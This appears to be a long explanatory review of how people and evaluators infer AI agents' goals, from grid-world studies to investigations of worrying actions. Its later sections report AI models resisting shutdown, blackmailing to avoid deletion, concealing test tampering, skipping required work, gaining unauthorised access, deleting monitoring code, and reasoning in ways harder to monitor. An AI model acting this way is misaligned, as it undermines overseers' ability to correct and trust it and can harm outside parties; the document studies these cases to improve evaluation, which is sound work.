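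Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that living things have their own purposes, whereas AI agents currently act for purposes others have imposed on them. If so, an observer can't assume that an AI agent wants even the things we expect any animal to want, such as food and safety.

An observer using inverse planning could be wrong about an AI agent's likely goals, costs, reliability (β) or beliefs, or could fail to consider its actual goal. Experiments show that people do misread AI systems, but it is harder to tell which of these errors is responsible.

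### Guessing where an agent is going

The most direct test is to show people part of an agent's path and ask where it is going. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, did this with 200 online workers. Each watched 25 paths on a small grid and chose between two goals. They were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the paper describes the mover only as "another agent", so it may not have been an AI.

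In a second experiment, which definitely used AI agents, another 300 workers saw two agents take four to eight actions and chose which of two goals each was heading for. Some agents took the shortest path, and others imitated how people had played the same game. Accuracy was between 55% and 60% for both kinds. Since the agents that moved like people were about as hard to read as the others, the main problem may have been that the paths were short and often ambiguous. We don't know how often a perfect observer would have been right, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall was human error.

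The remaining workers saw agents trained to be readable. During training, these agents received a bonus for actions that would help a simulated observer infer the right goal. This made people significantly more accurate at inferring the agents' goals, especially when the simulated observer expected an agent to make the mistakes people usually make.

In another experiment, 400 workers each played with one of five kinds of AI agent. The two players had to reach the same type of goal without talking to each other. People did best with an agent trained to allow for what they would infer from its movements. In one layout, this agent moved up to signal that it was going to the star, and 10 of 12 people joined it there. An agent trained by playing with copies of itself moved down, which gave people little information about its goal, and only 5 of 13 reached the same type of goal as the agent. In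 another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to commit to a goal first, and the agent trained to allow for people's inferences did about as well as the one trained with copies of itself.

People can infer the goals of artificial agents much better when they see more. For example, viewers of Ying and colleagues' physics animations usually identified the goals of shapes that a program controlled.

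Yu and colleagues' study of 200 workers also raises doubts about inverse planning as a model of how people infer goals. An inverse planner that assumed the agent would take the shortest path agreed with people's guesses only 50% of the time, and a version that allowed for human mistakes agreed 58% of the time. The fit was far closer in the maze experiments, but they used carefully chosen paths and averaged people's answers.

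### Watching a robot learn

Agents that are still learning are harder to read, because their behaviour keeps changing and some of it is random. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through the ice (*Can You See How I Learn?*, 2025). At least one inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety.

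This mistake is understandable. An agent that falls through the ice won't reach the exit, so it has a reason to avoid the holes even if avoiding danger isn't one of its goals. An observer could tell the two goals apart only where a riskier route had some other advantage, such as being quicker.

The interviews probably encouraged people to think the agent had a mind, because it appeared as an elf and one question was about its "brain". For a larger study with 34 people, Hilpert and colleagues switched to a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushes medication across a table. Participants read about each robot's task and rewards, then watched clips from early, middle and late in its training.

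In 816 written answers, people still read extra aims into the agents' behaviour. One was to place the medication safely for the patient, although the arm's rewards depended only on moving the box towards the target and getting it there. Another was to map out the area in more detail, which a robot supposedly wanted to do.

Participants were better at judging progress. After each clip, they estimated how far the robot had learned its task. Their estimates rose steadily, but that alone is weak evidence because most people would expect a robot to improve from one clip to the next. They also rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner at first and the slower one later, which matched the rewards the two robots actually earned. So people may judge an agent's performance fairly well even when they are wrong about some of its aims, though the study used only one training run for each robot.

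### Predicting what a chatbot will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) tested what people expect of an AI system before they have seen it act. In the study, 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices, then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in the same problems and one new one. Accurate predictions earned a bonus. The table shows the averages for four of the problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other player does.

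| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens staked, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale where 0 matches people's average choice and 1 matches GPT-4o's, the predictions scored between 0.08 and 0.20. In seven of the ten problems that people made predictions about, guessing the middle of the range would have been closer to GPT-4o's choice, partly because GPT-4o tends to give away about half of its tokens.

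People also expected GPT-4o to choose as they would. Someone who gave a stranger ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about three and a half more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in the new problem, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. This fits the theory that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation.

Assuming that others are like us works much better for predicting people than for predicting AI. When 300 other people predicted fellow participants' choices, they relied on their own preferences about as much, but their average predictions were far more accurate. For instance, they predicted that 56% would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did.

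He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions. Macrine (2026) suggests that fluent, responsive language makes people see an agent even when they know the system has no mind, because until recently only living beings could produce such language. If so, experience and education may not help much. But Macrine offers no new data for this hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why people also attribute aims to silent cleaning robots.

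GPT-4o is an old model, and newer models may make choices closer to what people expect. People's tendency to expect a model to choose as they would is likely to last longer, because people with different preferences can't all be right about the same model.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that a person who underestimates an AI's errors can be worse off when the AI improves. Suppose someone is typically off by 1 when they decide without studying the details, and they assume an AI's errors are half their real size. If the AI is off by 2.1, they expect it to be off by 1.05 and decide for themselves. If an update reduces its error to 1.9, they expect 0.95 and let the AI decide, so the error rises from about 1 to 1.9.

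### From one answer to the next

People usually see some of an AI system's successes and failures before they rely on it, and have to judge what these mean for the next task. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments of this kind, based on questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise their estimate after seeing its answer to a different question.

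For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often seemed to reason as they would about a person. If the model got an easy question wrong, they tended to expect it to fail a hard one too, but a correct answer made little difference.

A program trained to imitate these judgments predicted that people would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A failure is more informative when success is expected, so this difference isn't necessarily a bias.

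These habits can mislead people because a language model's abilities aren't related in the way a person's are. Llama-2 (70B) correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also worked out the positions of soccer players in one question but failed on another that was almost identical.

Vafa and colleagues used their imitation program to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. For users who rely on a model when they are at least 50% sure it will be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who need to be 99% sure, it came last with 0.379. They conclude that larger models can make people overconfident when mistakes have serious consequences. The effect looks small, since the best model at that threshold scored 0.392.

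Nobody appears to have repeated this study with models from 2025 or 2026. Current models answer most such exam questions correctly, so a new version would need harder tasks. Other studies suggest that people form one overall impression of an AI system. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried expectations from one task over to a different one.

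### Which assumption is wrong?

The table matches these results to the parts of an inverse planner that an observer could get wrong. None of the studies was designed to separate these errors, so the matches are interpretations, and some are much better supported than others.

| What the observer gets wrong | A possible mistaken assumption | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over goals | It wants what people want | He and colleagues |
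| Costs | Danger and tedium bother it as they bother people | Hilpert and colleagues |
| β | It makes mistakes as people do, and is equally reliable at everything | Yu and colleagues; Vafa and colleagues |
| Beliefs | It knows what a person in its place would know | None |
| Hypothesis set | Its goal is one that a person would think of | Some answers in Hilpert and colleagues |

The match is strongest for the *prior*, because the people who predicted GPT-4o's choices had seen none of them and had only their expectations to go on. The guessing game is an exception. Everyone in it wants to win, so people probably misjudged how far ahead GPT-4o would reason, not what it wanted. The best guess is two-thirds of the average, which is 33 if the others average 50, but 22 if they all work that out and guess 33.

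More observations can correct a wrong prior. Suppose an observer of the open grid initially gives A a probability of 10%. With β = 1, that probability rises to 24% after the steps east and north, and to 70% after another step north.

For *costs*, the match is conjecture. Observers who thought an agent wanted to be safe may have assumed that danger mattered to it, or they may just have been describing in ordinary words how it avoided the holes. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* gives a clearer example of the error, in which someone reasons that a person wouldn't go to such lengths just for a test, so an AI won't either.

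An AI agent can also seem obsessed if observers assume that each attempt at a task takes it as much effort as it would take a person. If each attempt takes a person 1 point of effort, someone who makes 50 attempts probably values the result at 50 points or more. If an attempt takes an AI agent 0.01 points, it might make the same 50 attempts for a result worth half a point.

The evidence about *β* is mixed. The agents that Yu and colleagues trained to be readable were clearest when trained on the assumption that observers expect human mistakes, which suggests that people do expect them. Vafa and colleagues' findings are less directly related to *β*, because they asked about exam answers and *β* describes choices between actions. But if people assume that an agent is equally reliable in every task, and it is less reliable in a new one, a single misstep could make them almost certain of the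 wrong goal, as in the grid example.

None of these studies tests whether people misjudge an AI agent's *beliefs*, but they probably often do. In the food-truck experiments, the display showed what the student could see, but people who use an AI agent often don't know everything it has read. If the agent deletes a folder that a colleague asked it to keep, it may have ignored the request or never received it.

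A *missing hypothesis* can't explain the low accuracy that Yu and colleagues found, because the true goal was always one of the two options. Hilpert and colleagues let people describe the robots in their own words, and some of the explanations were probably wrong. One explanation was that the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants", but its learning method only estimated how good each move was from each square. Many answers correctly described trial and error, so the right explanation did occur to people.

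### Should we describe AI agents as wanting things?

Writers on AI disagree about whether people should describe AI agents as having goals and intentions. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that treating these agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots", models that merely reproduce patterns in text. His main evidence is a recent security incident involving a large group of AI agents. Some planned while others carried out the plans, some did work that benefited only the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate.

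This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Goedecke is mostly explaining behaviour after the fact, and because people sometimes cooperate and sometimes refuse, the idea that AI agents are human-like fits either outcome. An observer who calls the running woman erratic has the same problem. Goedecke also points out that sceptics were still making fun of the idea of working AI agents in April 2025, but he concedes that they could have been wrong about what AI can do and still right about how human-like it is.

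His chess example supports a more modest claim. If the chess program Stockfish makes a puzzling move, saying that it is trying to protect its king helps explain the move. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and it doesn't require Stockfish to resemble a person in any other way. Cheung similarly distinguishes a weak form of anthropomorphism, used only for prediction, from a strong form, the assumption that AI is human in every respect. The GPT-4o experiment counts against assuming that an AI has typical human preferences, but an observer could still predict its choices well by treating it as an agent with different preferences.

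In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises people who treat the intentional stance as the only explanation worth pursuing. He often uses the intentional stance himself, but wants to combine it with the design stance, which means asking what the designers were trying to get the system to do. He also rejects a strict design stance that treats language models as completely predictable or their text as meaningless.

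Salvaggio's approach can support predictions about how an agent's behaviour would change if its designers trained it differently, which the intentional stance can't do alone. For example, someone who knew how researchers had trained the CoinRun agents could have expected that moving the coin during training would make agents more likely to go for it. Only watching the original agents would have given them little reason to expect this. But even someone who knew about the original training couldn't have used it to tell whether those agents would go for the coin or just keep going right.

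The two writers' views are closer than they seem, because Goedecke also bases his argument on the design of AI agents. He expects them to be human-like because they learn from human text and developers train them to have a personality.

Part of the disagreement is about responsibility, and better predictions wouldn't settle that part. Salvaggio worries that talking about a model's intentions shifts the blame from the company to the machine. Goedecke had already argued that it doesn't have to, since a company would be responsible if its interns broke into another firm's systems, even though interns have intentions.

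Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, similarly criticises AI safety researchers for projecting categories such as "intent" onto the models they test. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a wider debate about whether these models have human-like abilities or rely on shallow pattern matching, and trace it to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. People who disagree about the nature of language and cognition can still make the same predictions about what an agent will do.

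Where the predictions differ, researchers could test them by adapting the GPT-4o experiment for a current model. One group of participants could imagine a person doing the assistant's job, and another could read about how the developers trained the model. The group that predicted the model's choices more accurately would have the more useful way of thinking about it, at least for choices of that kind.

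## How can evaluators tell what an AI agent was trying to do?

Evaluators can put an AI agent in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail, read the reasoning that many agents write before they act, and sometimes inspect the model's internal states. These methods can rule out explanations that fit a single recording of the agent's behaviour, but they don't remove the theoretical limits on inferring goals from behaviour.

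### Scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

One approach is to pick a goal and measure how well it predicts what the agent does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance and calls its version *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how far an agent's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal at all, rather than inferring which goal the agent has, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

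For a goal g that the evaluator has in mind, the score is

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P_β(aₜ | sₜ, g) − log(1/nₜ)]

Here P_β is the softmax probability of the action, and nₜ is the number of actions available to the agent at step t. The formula sums over the steps of a path and averages over the agent's actual behaviour. The first term measures how well the goal predicts the agent's actions, and the second subtracts what random guessing would achieve. The evaluator uses the value of β that gives the highest score, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero. "Maximum entropy" refers to the softmax policy, which is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success.

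Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. With the best β, the model also gives an 80% probability of going towards the cheese. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

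A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The same reversal made a good chess player indistinguishable from a perverse one who wants to lose. MacDermott and colleagues point out that evaluators could fix this by giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than chance.

We can also compute the score for the open grid, where the agent steps east and then north. As before, Q uses the length of the shortest route. If the goal is A, a very high β fits best. Each step then has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/4 for a random move, and the score is 1.39. If the goal is B, the best β is 0.55 and the score is 0.29.

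An agent that took two steps east would score 2.77 for B, twice the first agent's score for A. At each step, only one move is efficient for B while two are efficient for A, so an agent is less likely to head for B by accident. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world with a cliff. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four in each direction, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would do well.

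They then had a program search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves. The resulting score stayed high even when the target area was large, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. An evaluator who relied on the search could therefore conclude that the agent's goal was narrower than it was.

The score also can't distinguish a final goal from a step towards it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its target only through an intermediate result, it will look at least as goal-directed towards that result as towards the target. For example, an agent with plans for next week will also look goal-directed about tomorrow.

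A score is only informative if the evaluator measures the right things. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions, so it would be pointless to score a language model on the text it produces. If the evaluator doesn't measure what the agent is actually pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low. Evaluators also need to try out other policies in the same environment, so they can't calculate MEG from recordings alone.

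### A language model in a grid world

An agent that fails to reach a goal may have been pursuing something else or may have found the task hard, and a behavioural score can't distinguish the two. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to do so by looking inside the model.

The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. It saw the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 to 15 squares wide and from completely open to maze-like, and checked whether each step lay on a shortest route. All steps did in open grids, compared with 67% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the agent's success didn't depend on the direction of the goal.

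When the agent needed a key to open a door on its way, it always reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient steps went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An evaluator who saw only these runs might think the agent wanted keys, like the game-playing agent that collected more of them than it could use.

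The researchers then trained *probes*, small networks that extract particular facts from a model's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified what was in each square of the grid about 70% of the time. Its estimates of where the agent and the goal were was off by less than two squares on average. The researchers used these outputs to build an approximate map of what the model seemed to represent, then worked out the best moves on that map.

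Of the steps that were inefficient on the real grid, 58% were efficient on the blurred map. This suggests that many of the agent's errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. As in the food-truck experiments, the agent's beliefs can explain inefficient steps, but here the probe provides evidence of those beliefs separate from the agent's path.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often efficient whatever the map looks like, so some of the matches are probably luck. As luck would predict, the share was highest in fairly open grids (88%) and lowest in mazes (37%). Overall, the agent's steps also matched the real grid slightly better than the blurred map (87% against 82.5%).

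Finding a map inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues changed the model's internal activity as if the agent or the goal had moved, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

### From a worrying action to a motive

Evaluators often have to start from a single bad action instead of a candidate goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on investigating such cases, gives the example of an AI company that catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model deleted the code because it thought the code was slowing things down, a filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them would probably be enough. But if the model was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way round the filter.

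The article counts a bad action as *misalignment* if the AI system knew it was going against the user's intent, and as a *mistake* if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. It lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, researchers planted defamatory material about the AI company Anthropic in the search results shown to its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception on behalf of its maker, but the model had taken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

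An investigator who considered only honesty and loyalty to Anthropic would have missed that explanation. But the article collects these cases to show that innocent explanations are common, so we can't use the cases to estimate how often a worrying action is as bad as it looks.

Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda set out a protocol for such investigations in *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper. It has two steps:

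1. **List possible motives.** The investigators read the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down before acting, and note what might be driving its behaviour.
2. **Change the situation.** They alter the instructions or the surroundings so that different motives predict different actions, and see what the agent does.

Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the investigators look for several independent experiments that point the same way.

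In terms of inverse planning, the first step produces a set of hypotheses, and in the second, investigators look for actions that are much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. This comparison with inverse planning is an interpretation, not part of the protocol. Unlike an inverse planning model, the investigators have no planner to calculate the likelihoods, so they have to judge for themselves what an agent with each motive would do.

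One of the team's cases involved Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It had to make a small addition to some software, but couldn't submit the change until it had fixed many older errors. In 13% of runs it found a way to avoid fixing them all, against its instructions, and it often mentioned in its reasoning how much work the fixes would be.

If the model was avoiding effort, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have said, when asked about the situation in the third person, that the errors could stay, but it never did. So this agent did seem to treat tedious work as something to avoid, although an observer would often be wrong to assume that of an AI.

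The investigators also tested whether the model realised that the user would object. They let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, assuming that an agent with something to hide would prefer a narrow review. The model was no more likely to choose a narrow review after avoiding the work than after doing it. This is weaker evidence, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to avoid the work but not to hide that it had. The article advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction like this fails, unless they have good reason to think the test would have worked.

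### An email to investors

The same researchers studied a case with many possible motives. They asked another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email in which a company in Myanmar asked investors for money. Among the company's documents, the model found a legal review showing that the company's largest client, a government agency, was using its product to monitor ethnic minorities. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about this to the email. In the others, it either improved the email without a warning or refused the task.

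The model's reasoning suggested that it might object to the surveillance, think the law required disclosure, or want to protect the investors or the company. The researchers changed the documents and instructions to test these motives.

| Change | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The legal review contains nothing worrying | 0% |
| The client monitors vehicles instead of people | 35% |
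| Nothing says that the model is working unsupervised | 51% |
| The documents say that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The documents include an assessment of the legal position | 56% |
| The instructions say that a warning would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |

Removing the ethical problem reduced warnings the most, but the model still gave one in more than a third of runs. Warnings became rare only when the researchers removed several reasons for them at once. An agent with several good reasons to act may still act after losing one, so testing motives one at a time can make each look unimportant. For example, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced warnings only from 65% to 59% by itself, but from 19% to 3% when most of the other reasons were already gone.

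The researchers also kept the documents the same and changed who would receive the email.

| Recipient | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| New investors | 65% |
| A company considering a takeover | 56% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A regulator | 23% |
| Readers of an internal newsletter | 16% |
| Landlords | 11% |

If the model's goal had been only to expose the surveillance, it would have had at least as much reason to tell a reporter or a regulator as an investor. The researchers conclude that it was mainly warning people who might lose money if they didn't know. The numbers fit that conclusion well, though the model may also have judged the subject out of place in a letter to a landlord.

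The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to how much each one mattered. When it had to justify its changes to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the runs with a warning, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. Of these three, ethics made the most difference when removed. When the researchers asked the model to rank its motives instead, it put human rights first, so its answers depended partly on how they asked.

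The experiments have their own weakness, because it is hard to change only one thing. A client that tracks vehicles is less shocking than one that tracks minorities, but it is also less likely to cause a scandal that would cost investors money. So some of the drop from 65% to 35% may reflect concern for the investors rather than for the people under surveillance.

### Why did some models resist being shut down?

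Researchers have disagreed more publicly about experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown.

The model may have been trying to keep running, or it may have been trying to finish the problems while unsure which instruction came first. The table gives probabilities, made up for this example, for what it would do in each case.

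| Behaviour | Wants to keep running | Wants to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| Resists under the original instructions | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Complies when told that shutdown comes first | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Suppose an evaluator initially considers the two motives equally likely. The model resists under the original instructions:

P(keep running | resists) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

The evaluator can infer almost nothing about the agent's motive from its resistance, even though the action is dramatic. Repeating the test would help only if the evaluator could be sure that one motive leads to resistance 95% of the time and the other 90%, and nobody knows the rates that precisely.

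Now the evaluator makes clear that shutdown takes priority, and the model complies. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 for wanting to keep running and 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882 for wanting to finish:

P(keep running | resists, then complies) = 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.882) = 0.24

If the model had resisted again, the probability that it wanted to keep running would have risen to 0.97. The second test is informative either way because the two motives predict different behaviour.

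Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an experiment of this kind on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also told that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
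| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the model look more rebellious than it was. Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to hand in the answers early. When the model failed to comply despite the advance warning, it always wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time with the clearer instructions.

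These results are strong evidence against a strong drive to survive, which the threat of being wiped should have triggered. They are harder to interpret as evidence about priorities, because the clearer instructions also told the model to keep asking for problems. This was added because the model had sometimes stopped responding, thinking that this was how to comply. The model also may not have believed the threat. In a third of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

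Palisade's follow-up, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when given a clearer, explicit instruction not to. The models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

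In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they weren't instructed to allow it. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction made it clearer that the model should comply even if it couldn't finish its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the message said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

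Thorstad offers four reasons not to treat the study as strong evidence that future AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The models weren't doing anything harmful, the study used only one task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated resistance. Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, however, so its result doesn't show that those instructions would work on that model. But the study's strongest instruction nearly eliminated Grok 4's resistance, which we would expect more from a model trying to finish its task than from one trying to survive.

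The two teams agree about much of this. One researcher on the Palisade study has since said that they never attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive, and that much of it came from something like a drive to complete tasks. The same researcher warns against reading too much into any one set of instructions. With enough searching, researchers can probably find wording that removes almost any behaviour, and other wording that produces it. How hard they searched therefore matters, and Palisade got its first result on about the second attempt.

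People still disagree about how worrying a task-completion motive is. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one critic argued that the experiments show *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of many goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on. According to the critic, clearer instructions outweighed the model's reason to resist without removing it. The critic expects such reasons to get stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

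Another participant replied that a narrow version of this is enough to explain the results: a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task it has just been given. A general version, in which a model protects itself whatever its task, could also be true, but the experiments provide no extra evidence for it. The participant added that if people can set a model's goals through instructions, they can also tell it that allowing shutdown always takes priority. The critic answered that this wouldn't help much if models worked out anew in each task that staying on was useful.

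Both sides can accept the same likelihoods and still disagree, because a model might mildly prefer to stay on but always put a clear instruction first. Such a model would comply in Google DeepMind's tests as reliably as one with no preference for staying on, and Google DeepMind accepts that its results don't rule this out. A better test for this preference would be to give the model no unfinished task and no instruction either way, and see what it chooses.

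The same questions came up after real incidents in 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. That willingness resembles the task-completion explanation of shutdown resistance. The fault would then lie less in the model's goal than in how little weight it gave to the harm done in reaching it. Anthropic published this diagnosis before finishing its detailed analysis. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) published its own investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked an outside software project during one of its tests.

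### Was the action against anyone's wishes?

Before investigators look for a bad motive, they need to establish that the action was bad. This can be hard in artificial tests. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes language models misbehave, acknowledges that four of its test situations are ambiguous. In one, the model learns that its parent company seems to be spying on a competitor, and the test is whether it tells someone who claims to be from the US Department of Justice. In another, a user tells the model to send an email opposing an important purchase of computer chips, and the test is whether it refuses. People could reasonably disagree about what a well-behaved model would do in either case, so the paper also reports its results without the four ambiguous situations.

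Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies attributing human-like misbehaviour to AI models need stronger evidence before anyone bases important safety decisions on them. The funding-email case suggests what that evidence might look like, since a control with an innocuous legal review produced no warnings. Without that control, the researchers couldn't have been sure that the surveillance had prompted the warnings.

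### What written reasoning and internal readings add

An agent's written reasoning is most useful for suggesting motives that investigators wouldn't have thought of. Few people would have guessed, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 thought someone was trying to hijack it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that even a monitor that was always right wouldn't be enough if it could only answer yes-or-no questions about an agent, because investigators would still have to know what to ask.

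Written reasoning is less reliable as proof of a motive. Evaluators can test it by removing sentences about a motive as the model writes and checking whether the model then acts differently. Singh and Kroiz's team did this with DeepSeek R1, which sometimes concealed that someone had tampered with a test. It concealed the tampering in 47% of runs when the culprit was an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7% when the culprit was a human developer. In its reasoning, the model often wrote that it should be consistent with its earlier self. Removing sentences about the earlier copy reduced concealment from 47% to 33%, so those sentences were at least part of the cause.

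In other cases, the sentences in a model's reasoning seem to make little difference to what it does. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes research on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. An investigator who took those sentences at face value would probably have inferred the wrong motive.

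Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can plan without writing its reasoning down could leave its real motive out of the record, even if it isn't trying to hide it.

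Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's work on *interpretability* (the study of what happens inside AI models), argues that this makes it more urgent to read models' internal activity directly. Investigations of bad behaviour often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already monitors its models partly with tools that translate their internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

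Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of the difficulties. A tool called the J-lens reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. It averages measurements from many positions in text, and some are so noisy that they spoil the result. An improved version mainly discards the worst groups of measurements and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

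Even an accurate readout may not show what the model was trying to do. If the word "shutdown" appears in it, the model may be planning to avoid a shutdown, planning to comply, or just processing the message it has received. As with the maps in the grid-world study, investigators also need to show that changing the internal state changes the behaviour.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the more basic problem that a model may not have a single motive to find. One part might produce an action that another part represents as wrong. The article therefore adopts something close to Dennett's intentional stance, and defines a motive as any simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour in many different situations. Evaluators can test for motives defined this way, but the value of attributing one depends on how well it predicts behaviour in situations that nobody has tried yet.

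Researchers can test their methods on models whose hidden tendencies they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to these tendencies when asked. Researchers can check whether an investigator's conclusions about these models are right, which they can't do for Kimi K2.5's email. However, a tendency that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

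Explaining one action is also a different task from finding a hidden tendency. To test whether investigators can explain an action, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests building two models that do the same bad thing, one on purpose and one by mistake, and having investigators tell them apart. The researchers have tried a rough version. In one record, a model with secret orders sends money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. In the other, a model pays the friend as asked, and the researchers then change the letter throughout the record, so that the model appears to have had the wrong address all along.
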